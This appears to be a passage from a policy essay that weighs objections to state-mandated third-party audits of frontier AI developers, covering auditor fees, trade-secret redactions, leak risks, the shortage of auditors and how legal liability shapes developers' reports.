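Cost is the easiest objection to answer for developers, since the Illinois audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. It may be a more serious problem for auditors. The state agency that will run California's register estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its costs through registration fees. If fees covered a cost of $5 million a year and 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 a year, which a large consulting company could afford more easily than a nonprofit. The legislature could avoid this by charging developers instead.

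Developers may also face similar audits under several states' laws. SB 813 calls for the state to accept work done to meet similar requirements where it can, and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law if Congress passes one.

Trade secrets are a good reason to keep parts of a report from the public, but not from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. A developer that decides for itself what counts as a secret can redact embarrassing findings along with valuable ones, and readers can't tell which are which. METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions helps with this. A regulator who could read the full report and overrule redactions would help more, though developers would then have to trust the regulator's security as well.

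Security is a bigger worry for AI than for factories, because some test results could help someone build a weapon, and every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. Reviewing the material on the developer's premises and devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, reduces that risk. But an auditor who can't take anything away has less evidence to show if the developer later disputes her findings. The six METR researchers at Anthropic have roughly the same access as many employees, so they probably add little to the risk of leaks.

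The shortage of qualified auditors may be the most serious practical problem. Most of the established evaluators are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted by CNBC, says they lack a viable business model. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that some will go unread.

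He is probably right about the volume, but an auditor doesn't have to read everything. Six people checking randomly chosen test records and incident logs could have an effect similar to that of the random checks on Australian skippers' logbooks, provided that the developer couldn't remove any records first. A small pool of auditors does make random assignment harder. With only three qualified organisations, the developer would still have a one in three chance of getting its favourite, though that is better than letting it choose. Legislators could also phase the rules in, as Illinois did by starting its audits in 2028, but a delay helps only if somebody pays to train auditors in the meantime.

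The last objection is that legal duties will lead lawyers to write the reports. They know that the state can use a frank admission against the company, as California is doing with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, and that a vague sentence is hard to prove misleading. The exceptions for reasonable statements made in good faith protect honest mistakes, but not a developer that honestly reports a serious failure. Regulators might therefore need to reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations, as the American environmental regulator does.

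More specific questions would help too. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments and their results, which leaves a careful drafter plenty of discretion over what to say. A form could instead require developers to state how many test results the system card leaves out, and an Illinois auditor could check that number against the test records.
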